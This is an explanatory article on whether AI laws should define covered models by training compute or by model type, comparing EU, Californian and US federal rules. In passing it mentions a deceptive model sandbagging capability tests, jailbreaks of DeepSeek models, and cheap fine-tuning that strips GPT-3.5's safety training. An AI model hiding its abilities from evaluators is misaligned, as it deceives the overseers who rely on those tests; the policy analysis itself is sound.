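# Regulating AI by training compute or by type of model: should the law single out large language models?

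## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Every law on artificial intelligence (AI) has to define the systems it covers, and legislators, companies and researchers disagree about how to write that definition. Suppose a legislature wants the developers of dangerous AI to test their systems and report accidents, but doesn't want these rules to apply to the maker of an ordinary spreadsheet. The statute could name a technology, such as the large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT. It could set a numerical threshold, most often for the amount of computation used to train the system. Or the definition could depend on what the system can do, who built it, what people use it for, or how many people use it.

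A legal definition of AI can be so broad that it covers ordinary software such as spreadsheets. In 2021 the European Commission proposed to define AI as any software that uses one of a list of techniques and can generate outputs such as "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), a critique from the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany, objected that this wording would class almost all software as AI, including software unrelated to AI. EU legislators later narrowed the definition.

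### Four names for overlapping groups of models

A *large language model* (LLM) is a model trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which can then write, answer questions, produce code and act through tools. It is essentially one very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. Post-training then makes the model usable as an assistant. Meta's engineers report in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that their pre-trained model had a rich understanding of language but did not yet follow instructions. In post-training, they used worked examples and human feedback to teach it to follow them, and also taught it to use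 tools.

*Foundation model* is a wider term. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, coined it for any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. They rejected "language model" as too narrow because the same methods were already being used on images, speech and protein sequences. They also rejected "general-purpose model" because it did not convey that such a model is unfinished and needs adapting before it does a particular job. California's law uses their term for models that are trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for governing the most capable models, counts a large crawl of the web as broad data but not a collection of weather data, and concedes that the concept may be too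 vague for a statute.

The EU's AI Act uses the term *general-purpose AI model* for a model that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*, a page from the German regulator, gives the full wording, which exempts models still in research or prototyping before they reach the market. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, adds a guide to size. Models with at least a billion parameters count as general if their developers trained them on a large amount of data by self-supervision, a method in which the correct answers come from the data itself, such as the next word of a sentence. An image or audio model can also qualify if it is flexible enough, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, so a general-purpose model need not be a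 language model. A language model can also be too small to meet the recital's guide. The smallest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 125 million parameters by the count in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), an eighth of the size in the recital.

The Act also distinguishes models from AI systems, and its *Recital 97* justifies this by the need for legal certainty. ChatGPT, a product with an interface and users, is a system. It runs on a model that other products can also use.

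*Frontier model* is the loosest of the four terms. In ordinary use it means one of the most capable models of its time, so the models it covers change as better ones appear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide deployment for at least a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) quotes that definition and offers a similar one covering models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. *Frontier AI Regulation* defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. California's statute defines the term by a quantity of computation instead of by capability or danger. A model therefore stays frontier in California until the law is amended, whereas under the Forum's definition it loses that status once enough newer models overtake it.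 *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), which collects the competing definitions, notes that some people call the term hype.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a different unit that measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens compute to the distance a car has traveled. A slow car can cover the same distance as a fast one if it drives for longer, and slow chips can train the same model as fast ones if they run for longer. Training compute does not include inference compute, which is the computation used to run the finished model when it answers users' questions.

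The standard estimate of training compute needs only two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backward through the calculation to find out how to change each parameter, which takes about 4 more.

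Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows the formula at work. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. It is nearly four times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but well under half of the 10^26 threshold in California's law. Training the full-size GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1/120 as much.

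The estimate is rough, and it depends on which parameters and training stages are counted. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active ones. Its table includes Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. Six times the active parameters times the tokens gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the EU's threshold. Using all 400 billion parameters by mistake would give 4.1 × 10^25, which is above it. There is also no agreed standard for which stages of training to include, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run.

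Kaplan and colleagues studied how a language model's prediction error depends on its size, data and compute, and found a smooth relationship. With size and data in the best proportion, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 percent. That regularity is a large part of why a count of training operations later looked usable in a statute, although error in predicting text does not measure danger.

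### The coverage test and the duty

Much of the debate conflates a statute's *coverage test*, which sets which models, products or companies the law applies to, with the duties it imposes on those companies. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts the two in separate sections. One section defines a frontier model by its training compute and a "large frontier developer" by its revenue. The next requires any developer of a frontier model to publish a short report with each release, covering such things as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

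What a law covers and what it requires are separate questions. A legislature could keep California's definition word for word and add a licensing requirement, which would make the law far more burdensome, or it could keep the duties and apply them to every chatbot on the market. People can likewise think published safety plans are useless without objecting to the compute threshold, or support the plans and still think the threshold is in the wrong place. The state laws enacted so far impose fairly similar duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

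Drafters sometimes apply a requirement to types of AI it doesn't fit. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a New Mexico bill, HB 60, which defines AI broadly enough to include chatbots but requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A bank can list the factors in a credit-scoring model, but no such list exists for a model trained on trillions of tokens of text.

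Six kinds of coverage test recur in the debate. Several closely resemble tests in older law, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert working group, describes.

- A compute threshold covers a model once its training compute passes a stated number, much as US clean-air rules require permits from plants that emit more than a set tonnage.
- A type-based rule covers a named kind of model or output, such as language generation.
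- With a capability-based rule, coverage depends on what tests show a model can do, or on what its developer should reasonably expect; the older parallel is laboratory testing of children's products for lead.
- A developer-based rule depends on a feature of the company, such as revenue or research spending, in the way that US labor law exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual sales from some record-keeping.
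- A use-based rule follows the job the system does, for example screening applicants for work, whatever technique is inside.
- A user-count rule applies once enough people use the product, as the EU's rules for very large online platforms do at 45 million monthly users.

A single statute can combine several of these criteria, as California's does with compute and revenue. They can be measured at different times. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can test capabilities only once the model is finished and count users only after its release. A duty to take care over the training data would come too late if the developer learned only after release that the law applied.

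### Over-inclusive and under-inclusive rules

A landlord who wants no biting dogs in the building bans all dogs over 20 kilograms. The ban is *over-inclusive* because it keeps out a placid old Labrador, and *under-inclusive* because it allows a bad-tempered terrier. The landlord chose weight because weighing a dog takes seconds, while temper is hard to measure. Weight would have been a sensible test if the worry had been the strain on an old elevator.

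Lawyers use the two words in the same way. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a definition over-inclusive if it includes cases that do not need regulation given the law's objective, and under-inclusive if it omits cases that do. He finds both faults in existing definitions of AI. Definitions based on a machine's ability to achieve goals cover game-playing programs, which hardly need regulation. They can also leave out a self-driving car that fails to recognize pedestrians reliably, because such a car does not achieve its goals. Schuett also wants a definition to be precise, understandable, easy to apply, and able to survive technical change, and these aims can conflict.

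The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes over-inclusion as a compliance tax, because developers must complete audits and reports for models that pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. Under-inclusion leaves a risky model outside the rules that legislators wrote for it. A numerical threshold will probably produce some errors of both kinds because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes, most risks rise gradually while a threshold divides companies sharply into two groups.

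### How the question arose

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most rules on AI concerned systems that did one job, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers. Wang and colleagues explain that those systems were comparatively easy to define and check because developers trained them on records with known outcomes. An auditor could hold some records back, compare the system's predictions with the actual outcomes, and see whether it treated one group worse than another. The kind of model behind ChatGPT could write a children's story, draft a contract or debug a program, and each use raised different concerns. These uses had mostly technical features in common, such as the model's size and the compute used to train it, so regulators who wanted to regulate the model itself had little else to define it by.

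In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested 10^26 FLOP as one possible threshold, but said that none of the definitions it had considered was fully satisfying. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 adopted that number for reporting requirements, when no model on the market had reached it. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in 2025, by which time the EU had enacted a lower threshold. California returned to 10^26 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted matching definitions. A bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives would put the same definition into federal law.

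## How a training-compute threshold works in law

The number in a compute threshold, 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the American laws, is only part of the test for whether a law applies. Drafters also have to decide which operations to include, who adds them up, when the duties begin, whether a developer can contest the result, and who may change the number later. The laws differ on these points even where they use the same number.

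The EU, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted training-compute thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups the three state laws with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, in September 2024. One of his objections was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost.

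Congress has not yet passed such a law. A federal proposal first appeared as a discussion draft soon after the Illinois legislature passed its bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and Trahan published a revision in November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, and that two stronger proposals now compete with it (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

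| Law or bill | Threshold (operations) | What follows from crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in 2025 |
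| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and a training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly outside audit | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Release reports and incident reports; a published safety framework from large developers | Enacted in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Transparency, safety framework, incident reporting | Enacted |
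| Illinois S.B. 315 | 10^26 | Transparency, safety framework, incident reporting | Enacted in 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10^26 in the July 2026 text | Published safety framework and yearly outside audit for large developers | Pending; revised in November 2026 |

### Which operations count

The EU counts training compute most broadly. The relevant recital, quoted in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024, Centre for the Governance of AI), includes the computation used in every activity meant to make a model more capable before its developer deploys it. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Synthetic data is material that one model produces for training another. The computation used to generate it counts towards the total even though no model is being trained at that step.

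California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not list compute used to generate synthetic data. Suppose a developer spends 9.5 × 10^25 operations on training a model and another 10^25 on writing synthetic textbooks to train it. The EU's method counts both, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. In California, the developer could argue for a total of 9.5 × 10^25, just under the state's threshold. A regulator could disagree, because the statute provides that the total "shall include" the listed stages, so the list may not be exhaustive.

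Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They point out that the scaling laws that make compute informative relate performance to pre-training compute, and that there is no comparable evidence for a combined total. Because other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, a cumulative rule could also require endless recounts. Finally, fine-tuning used little compute, usually about 1 percent of the pre-training total and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Since 2024, however, developers have put far more computation into reinforcement learning, especially for models that reason at length before they answer, so a count limited to pre-training would now omit a substantial part of the total. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training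 compute would. They suggest that regulators allow for this with a safety margin when they choose the threshold.

Counting later training complicates the treatment of companies that adapt someone else's model. A startup might download a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and spend very little on fine-tuning it, yet the adapted model's total would still exceed the threshold. SB 1047, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), had a second threshold for such cases. The startup would have become the developer of a new covered model only if its own fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. SB 53 has no second threshold, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the test. This appears to exclude the startup, since the original developer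 performed nearly all the operations.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows California's counting rule but replaces "material modifications" with "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, and gives releasing the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) as an example. Releasing weights takes no training compute, so the definition fits the counting rule badly. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the rule as the original run plus any later substantial modification.

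A smaller difference is the kind of arithmetic counted. The executive order and both California texts refer to "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU counts only floating-point ones. Almost all training currently uses floating-point arithmetic. If that changed, a developer could do a very large training run in integers, and little of it would count toward the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler recommend the plain word "operations".

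### Who counts, and when the duties begin

Developers calculate their own training compute. They can use the formula 6 × N × D, which is based on the model, or multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, ten thousand chips would reach the EU's threshold in a little over five weeks and California's in about a year. Real runs take longer because chips never work at full speed throughout.

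There is no standard method for estimating training compute. Heim and Koessler recommend the Frontier Model Forum's guidance but think the exact choice matters little, because the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year and soon exceeds any error in the estimate. That is true of the industry as a whole, but the choice still matters to a company whose estimate is 9.8 × 10^25 operations, just below a threshold of 10^26, since another method could put it over.

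SB 1047 would also have required developers to calculate the cost of the run at average cloud-computing prices on the day training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, assuming a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. At that price, a run of exactly 10^26 operations would have fallen below the bill's $100 million threshold, and coverage would have started near 1.4 × 10^26. They also report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every 2.1 years. After one such doubling, $100 million would pay for about 2.9 × 10^26 operations. The dollar condition would therefore have raised the effective compute threshold each year without any vote or regulation.

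The laws' duties also begin at different times. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, when a model crosses the threshold or is going to cross it. The executive order required companies to report both planned and ongoing training. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring a developer to have cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol before starting to train.

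Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run, but it doesn't have to tell anyone that the run has started. Its public report is due when it releases the model. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months by default. Officials may hear of a powerful model before the public does, but only if the company is already using it internally.

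### Presumption or fixed line

Under the EU's AI Act, the legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, but the provider may present evidence that the model poses no systemic risk.

The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Heim and Koessler list the criteria it considers, which include the number of parameters, the quality of the training data and the number of users. A model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The legal test is still capability and impact, and the compute total determines whether the provider has to argue that a model fails the test or the Commission has to argue that it meets it.

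California's compute threshold applies regardless of how a model performs in safety tests. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if every test finds it harmless, and one trained with 9 × 10^25 is not, even if tests find that it can help someone build a weapon. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed. For now, the statute only encourages developers to report safety incidents involving models below the threshold.

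With a fixed threshold, companies know whether the law covers them, and the state needs no staff to hear arguments about individual models. When the law only requires a short report, a developer covered by mistake has little extra work to do. The lack of a right to appeal would matter more if California ever used the same definition to require licenses or ban models.

### Who may change the number

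The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't reopen the AI Act. The Act gives algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons for doing so. Heim and Koessler think the second reason may rest on a misunderstanding. Better algorithms allow a given number of operations to produce a more capable model, whereas better chips only make the operations cheaper. More companies then cross the threshold, but a model trained with 10^25 operations is no more dangerous than before.

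In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly. California's SB 1047 would have let a state body, the Government Operations Agency, set a new compute threshold from 2027. Under SB 53, only the legislature can change the definitions, but California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to do so by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

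Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce would review the threshold at least every two years and could raise it but never lower it. The same section directs this official to set the threshold so that it covers models that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that don't. If better algorithms made models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, following that direction would require a lower threshold, which only Congress could set. Several proposals would lower the American threshold for similar reasons.

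A threshold could also adjust automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at one tenth of the compute used for the largest model at any given time. The EU, the executive order and California all instead set a fixed number and provided for its review.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defense of these thresholds. Their central claim is that training compute helps a regulator estimate risk, because more compute lowers a model's prediction error and lower error tends to come with greater ability at practical tasks. Greater ability allows more harm if someone misuses the model or if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. More capable models also attract more users who rely on them for more important work, so a failure affects more people.

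All of these links are loose. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, at least for a while, and abilities can appear to jump suddenly while error falls smoothly. The last link depends heavily on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Greater ability can also reduce some risks, because more accurate models make fewer mistakes. Heim and Koessler know of no data showing whether greater ability raises risk more than it lowers it. In the simplest statistical model, where each quantity depends only on the one before it, the correlations multiply, so three links of 0.8 each would leave a correlation of about 0.5 between compute and risk. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" while still thinking it informative.

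Heim and Koessler's other arguments are practical. Compute is a single number that engineers can calculate cheaply from a model's specifications or hardware records, and it does not become obsolete as benchmarks do when models master them. It is also hard to game. A developer could evade a capability test by training a model to do badly on it while keeping the underlying ability, but cutting training compute without changing the algorithms produces a weaker model, so evading a compute threshold also removes some of the danger. Better algorithms do let later developers reach the same ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler call this natural progress rather than evasion, but the regulator still misses a capable model.

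Timing matters just as much to them. Developers plan such expensive runs in detail, so the law can require precautions during the run. A security rule that depends on later test results comes too late if thieves can copy a dangerous model in the week it is finished.

Outsiders can check the count too. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design or its training data. The executive order had a separate reporting rule for large computing clusters, and SB 1047 defined such a cluster as one capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, that cluster would pass 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Its operator would therefore have a good idea whether a customer could be training a covered model.

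The last advantage is that training cost rises with compute. On the same assumption about rental prices, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. A university laboratory or small startup is therefore unlikely to reach such a threshold by accident. This protection weakens as chips improve. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 2.1 years, a $70 million run will cost $7 million after about seven years.

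### How compute compares with other measures

Heim and Koessler rate compute against ten alternatives, based on their own initial judgments rather than measurements. The table shows their ratings for compute and six of the alternatives.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before training? | Outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
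| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Prediction error (loss) | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | No | Medium |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
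| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

Some measures correlate more closely with risk than compute does, but each has a practical defect. Compute's advantage is in the other columns of the table.

Capability tests examine what a regulator cares about, but small changes in the wording of a question can change the results considerably, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability. A company or a deceptive model could also deliberately lower the model's test scores, which researchers call sandbagging. Risk estimates, which assign a likelihood and a severity to each possible harm, would be the ideal measure, but for a new technology with little accident history, they depend mostly on expert judgment.

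*Effective compute* is meant to account for better algorithms. If a new method achieves with 2.5 × 10^25 operations what used to take 10^26, the model's effective compute is 10^26. Calculating it requires a test for deciding when two models are equally capable, and researchers have not agreed on one. Heim and Koessler consider the idea promising but advise regulators not to use it yet.

The number of users is a good guide to the harm that accidents could do, but not to the harm from a model that someone steals before release. Parameters are easy to count, but developers can remove many of them from a finished model without making it much less capable.

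### A first filter

Heim and Koessler conclude from these ratings that a crude measure can justify light and provisional duties, while expensive or permanent ones need a measure that follows risk more closely. They therefore argue that regulators should use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, then test those models to decide which safeguards their developers must adopt. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which Heim co-wrote, likewise treats a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny. Other regulators already work in two stages. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

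Under this scheme, compute alone can trigger some precautions, such as cybersecurity during training, as long as developers may drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. Many other rules should not depend on compute. Bias in hiring depends on how an employer uses a system, and models of any size can infringe copyright or privacy. Heim and Koessler also see no reason for criminal law or liability for accidents to depend on compute.

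The EU's presumption is close to this design, since a provider can rebut it. SB 53 also resembles it. Above 10^26 operations, a large developer must write down the capabilities it would consider catastrophic, test its models for them and apply safeguards based on the results. Testing therefore determines the safeguards once compute has brought a company under the law, but the developer decides which capabilities matter and what level of them is unacceptable. SB 1047 fits less well because it attached a shutdown requirement and a full safety protocol to compute and cost alone, although its ban on releasing a model depended on an assessment of the actual risk.

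According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised FRONTIER Act and the two rival federal bills would all let the government block dangerous models. By Heim and Koessler's reasoning, officials could use a compute total to decide which models to examine, but it would be a poor basis for blocking one.

### Why the count falls mostly on language models

Operations count equally toward a compute threshold whether they train an image generator or a chatbot. The executive order and SB 1047 applied to any AI model above their thresholds. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are narrower because a model must also be a foundation model, and the EU's threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission uses a separate figure of 10^23 FLOP, together with the type of output, to decide which models are general-purpose. A sufficiently flexible video or sound model would still qualify as a foundation model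 or a general-purpose model.

In practice, the models above the threshold have been language models. By July 2024, Heim and Koessler had identified four that reached 10^25 operations, according to official reports or outside estimates: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5. Gemini handles images and sound as well as text.

The formula for training compute helps explain this. To reach 10^26 operations, a specialist model with one billion parameters would have to process about 1.7 × 10^16 tokens, roughly a thousand times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Few fields have anything like that much data. Written language has trillions of tokens, and its scaling laws are the best established, so a company about to spend $70 million on training has some idea of what it will get.

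A compute threshold set for general-purpose models can miss specialized biological ones. Specialized tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters more. Executive Order 14110 therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. One model had probably crossed the lower threshold by mid-2024.

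Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for such tools, because there is little evidence on scaling and a regulator might struggle to oversee the many laboratories that can afford training runs of that size. They see a better case for a threshold on language models trained on biological data, such as ESM3, which have a range of uses. Either way, a drafter who wants to cover biology has to name the kind of data, so the rule no longer applies equally to every type of model.

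A threshold of 10^26 operations also leaves out most language models, even one as large as Llama 3.1 405B. These laws single out the language models trained with the most computation only because developers have chosen to use more computation on them than on other systems. If a company used as much to train a general model for controlling robots, California's definition would cover that model too.

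## What a compute threshold misses and where to set it

Developers get more out of the same amount of computation every year, and they also improve models in ways that add little or nothing to the operation count. A model that would have needed 10^26 operations to train in 2023 may need far fewer in 2027, and a law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would then no longer cover it. Much of the argument about where to set the threshold depends on how fast this happens.

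### Better algorithms

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold fall each year. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to C₁ is:

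t = log(C₀ / C₁) / log(r)

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in about 2.1 years (log(10) / log(3)). But the study's estimate of the halving time is uncertain, ranging from 5 to 14 months, which makes a large difference to how often a legislature should review its threshold.

| Halving time | Fall in compute per year | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 | Time from 10^27 to 10^25 |
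|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |

President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, a little over three years ago. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, matching a 10^26 model from that time would now take about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold.

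DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has released capable models of about this size. Its V3 model of December 2024 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that California's threshold would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak (using prompts to get past a model's safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A model's resistance to such attacks depends on how its developer trained and protected it, which a count of operations does not measure.

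Some evidence suggests that the usual estimate exaggerates the drift for small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small models with and without the main inventions of the period. The inventions they tested explained less than a tenfold efficiency gain, whereas the earlier estimate implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Most of the missing gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run, so developers with little compute have gained much less than the average suggests. This is reassuring about very small models, but less so about a run of 10^25 operations, which is large by historical standards.

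Defenders of thresholds can also point to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which notes that better algorithms let more developers reach a given ability but also let the developers with the most compute go further. A dangerous new ability is therefore likely to appear first in one of the largest training runs, where a high threshold would bring it to a regulator's attention. Society then has some time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. On this view, the threshold gives early warning, and somebody has to act on it, for instance by fixing software flaws before cheaper models can find them. The threshold does not keep the ability under regulation once it has spread.

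### Computing at the time of use

A trained model can use more computation on a hard question by writing out a longer chain of reasoning, or by making many attempts and choosing the best. The statutes do not count this computation. At roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters that processes ten million tokens on one problem uses about 2 × 10^18 operations. A thousand copies doing the same would use 2 × 10^21, still only one part in 50,000 of California's threshold.

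Extra computation at the time of use can partly substitute for training, and the gain in ability can be large. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a small model given extra computation on mathematics problems with a model 14 times its size, keeping the total computation equal. The small model did better on problems it could already solve some of the time, but extra training worked better on the hardest problems.

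A legislature could not easily fix this by adding inference to the count. Before release, a developer does not know how long customers will run a model, and some customers may run downloaded copies on their own machines. Total inference across all users would also mostly measure a model's popularity. A chatbot that answers a billion simple questions would use far more inference than a model that spends a week looking for a flaw in one bank's software.

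The expense limits misuse for now, because someone who needs a thousand times the usual computation for each task can attempt fewer tasks. But computing gets cheaper, and developers can train the next model on the successful attempts so it needs fewer attempts.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Some of the changes that matter most for safety take almost no compute. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with many harmful requests it had previously refused (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). The fine-tuning undid the model's safety training without adding any important knowledge.

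The existing laws handle this poorly because they are designed to catch large modifications. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is 3.3 × 10^25. The rule sensibly spares a company that adapts a model to answer questions about its products, but stripping out the safeguards also takes far less compute than the rule requires. Since the original model was above the law's training-compute threshold, the practical protection is to require its developer to consider such changes before releasing the weights.

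*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It lets a developer copy some of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of worked answers, which takes about 2 × 10^23 operations. A student with 30 billion parameters then trains on ten trillion tokens, including those answers, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Even under the EU's broad method, which counts both, the total is only 2 × 10^24. Training the teacher may have taken a hundred times as many operations, but none of the statutes expressly adds those to the student's total.

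A distilled model is usually weaker than its teacher on difficult or unfamiliar tasks, and its developer needs access to the teacher's outputs. So distillation spreads abilities from models covered by the law to uncovered ones, but it does not by itself produce abilities that regulators have never seen.

### The objections of 2024

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the fullest early case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that compute thresholds as governments had written them were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast. As evidence, she noted that newer small models kept beating older large ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, a year-older model with more than twenty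 times as many parameters. The gap in compute is narrower because Meta trained Llama on much more text, but Llama still used only about a fifth as much compute as Falcon. The standard formula gives about 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon.

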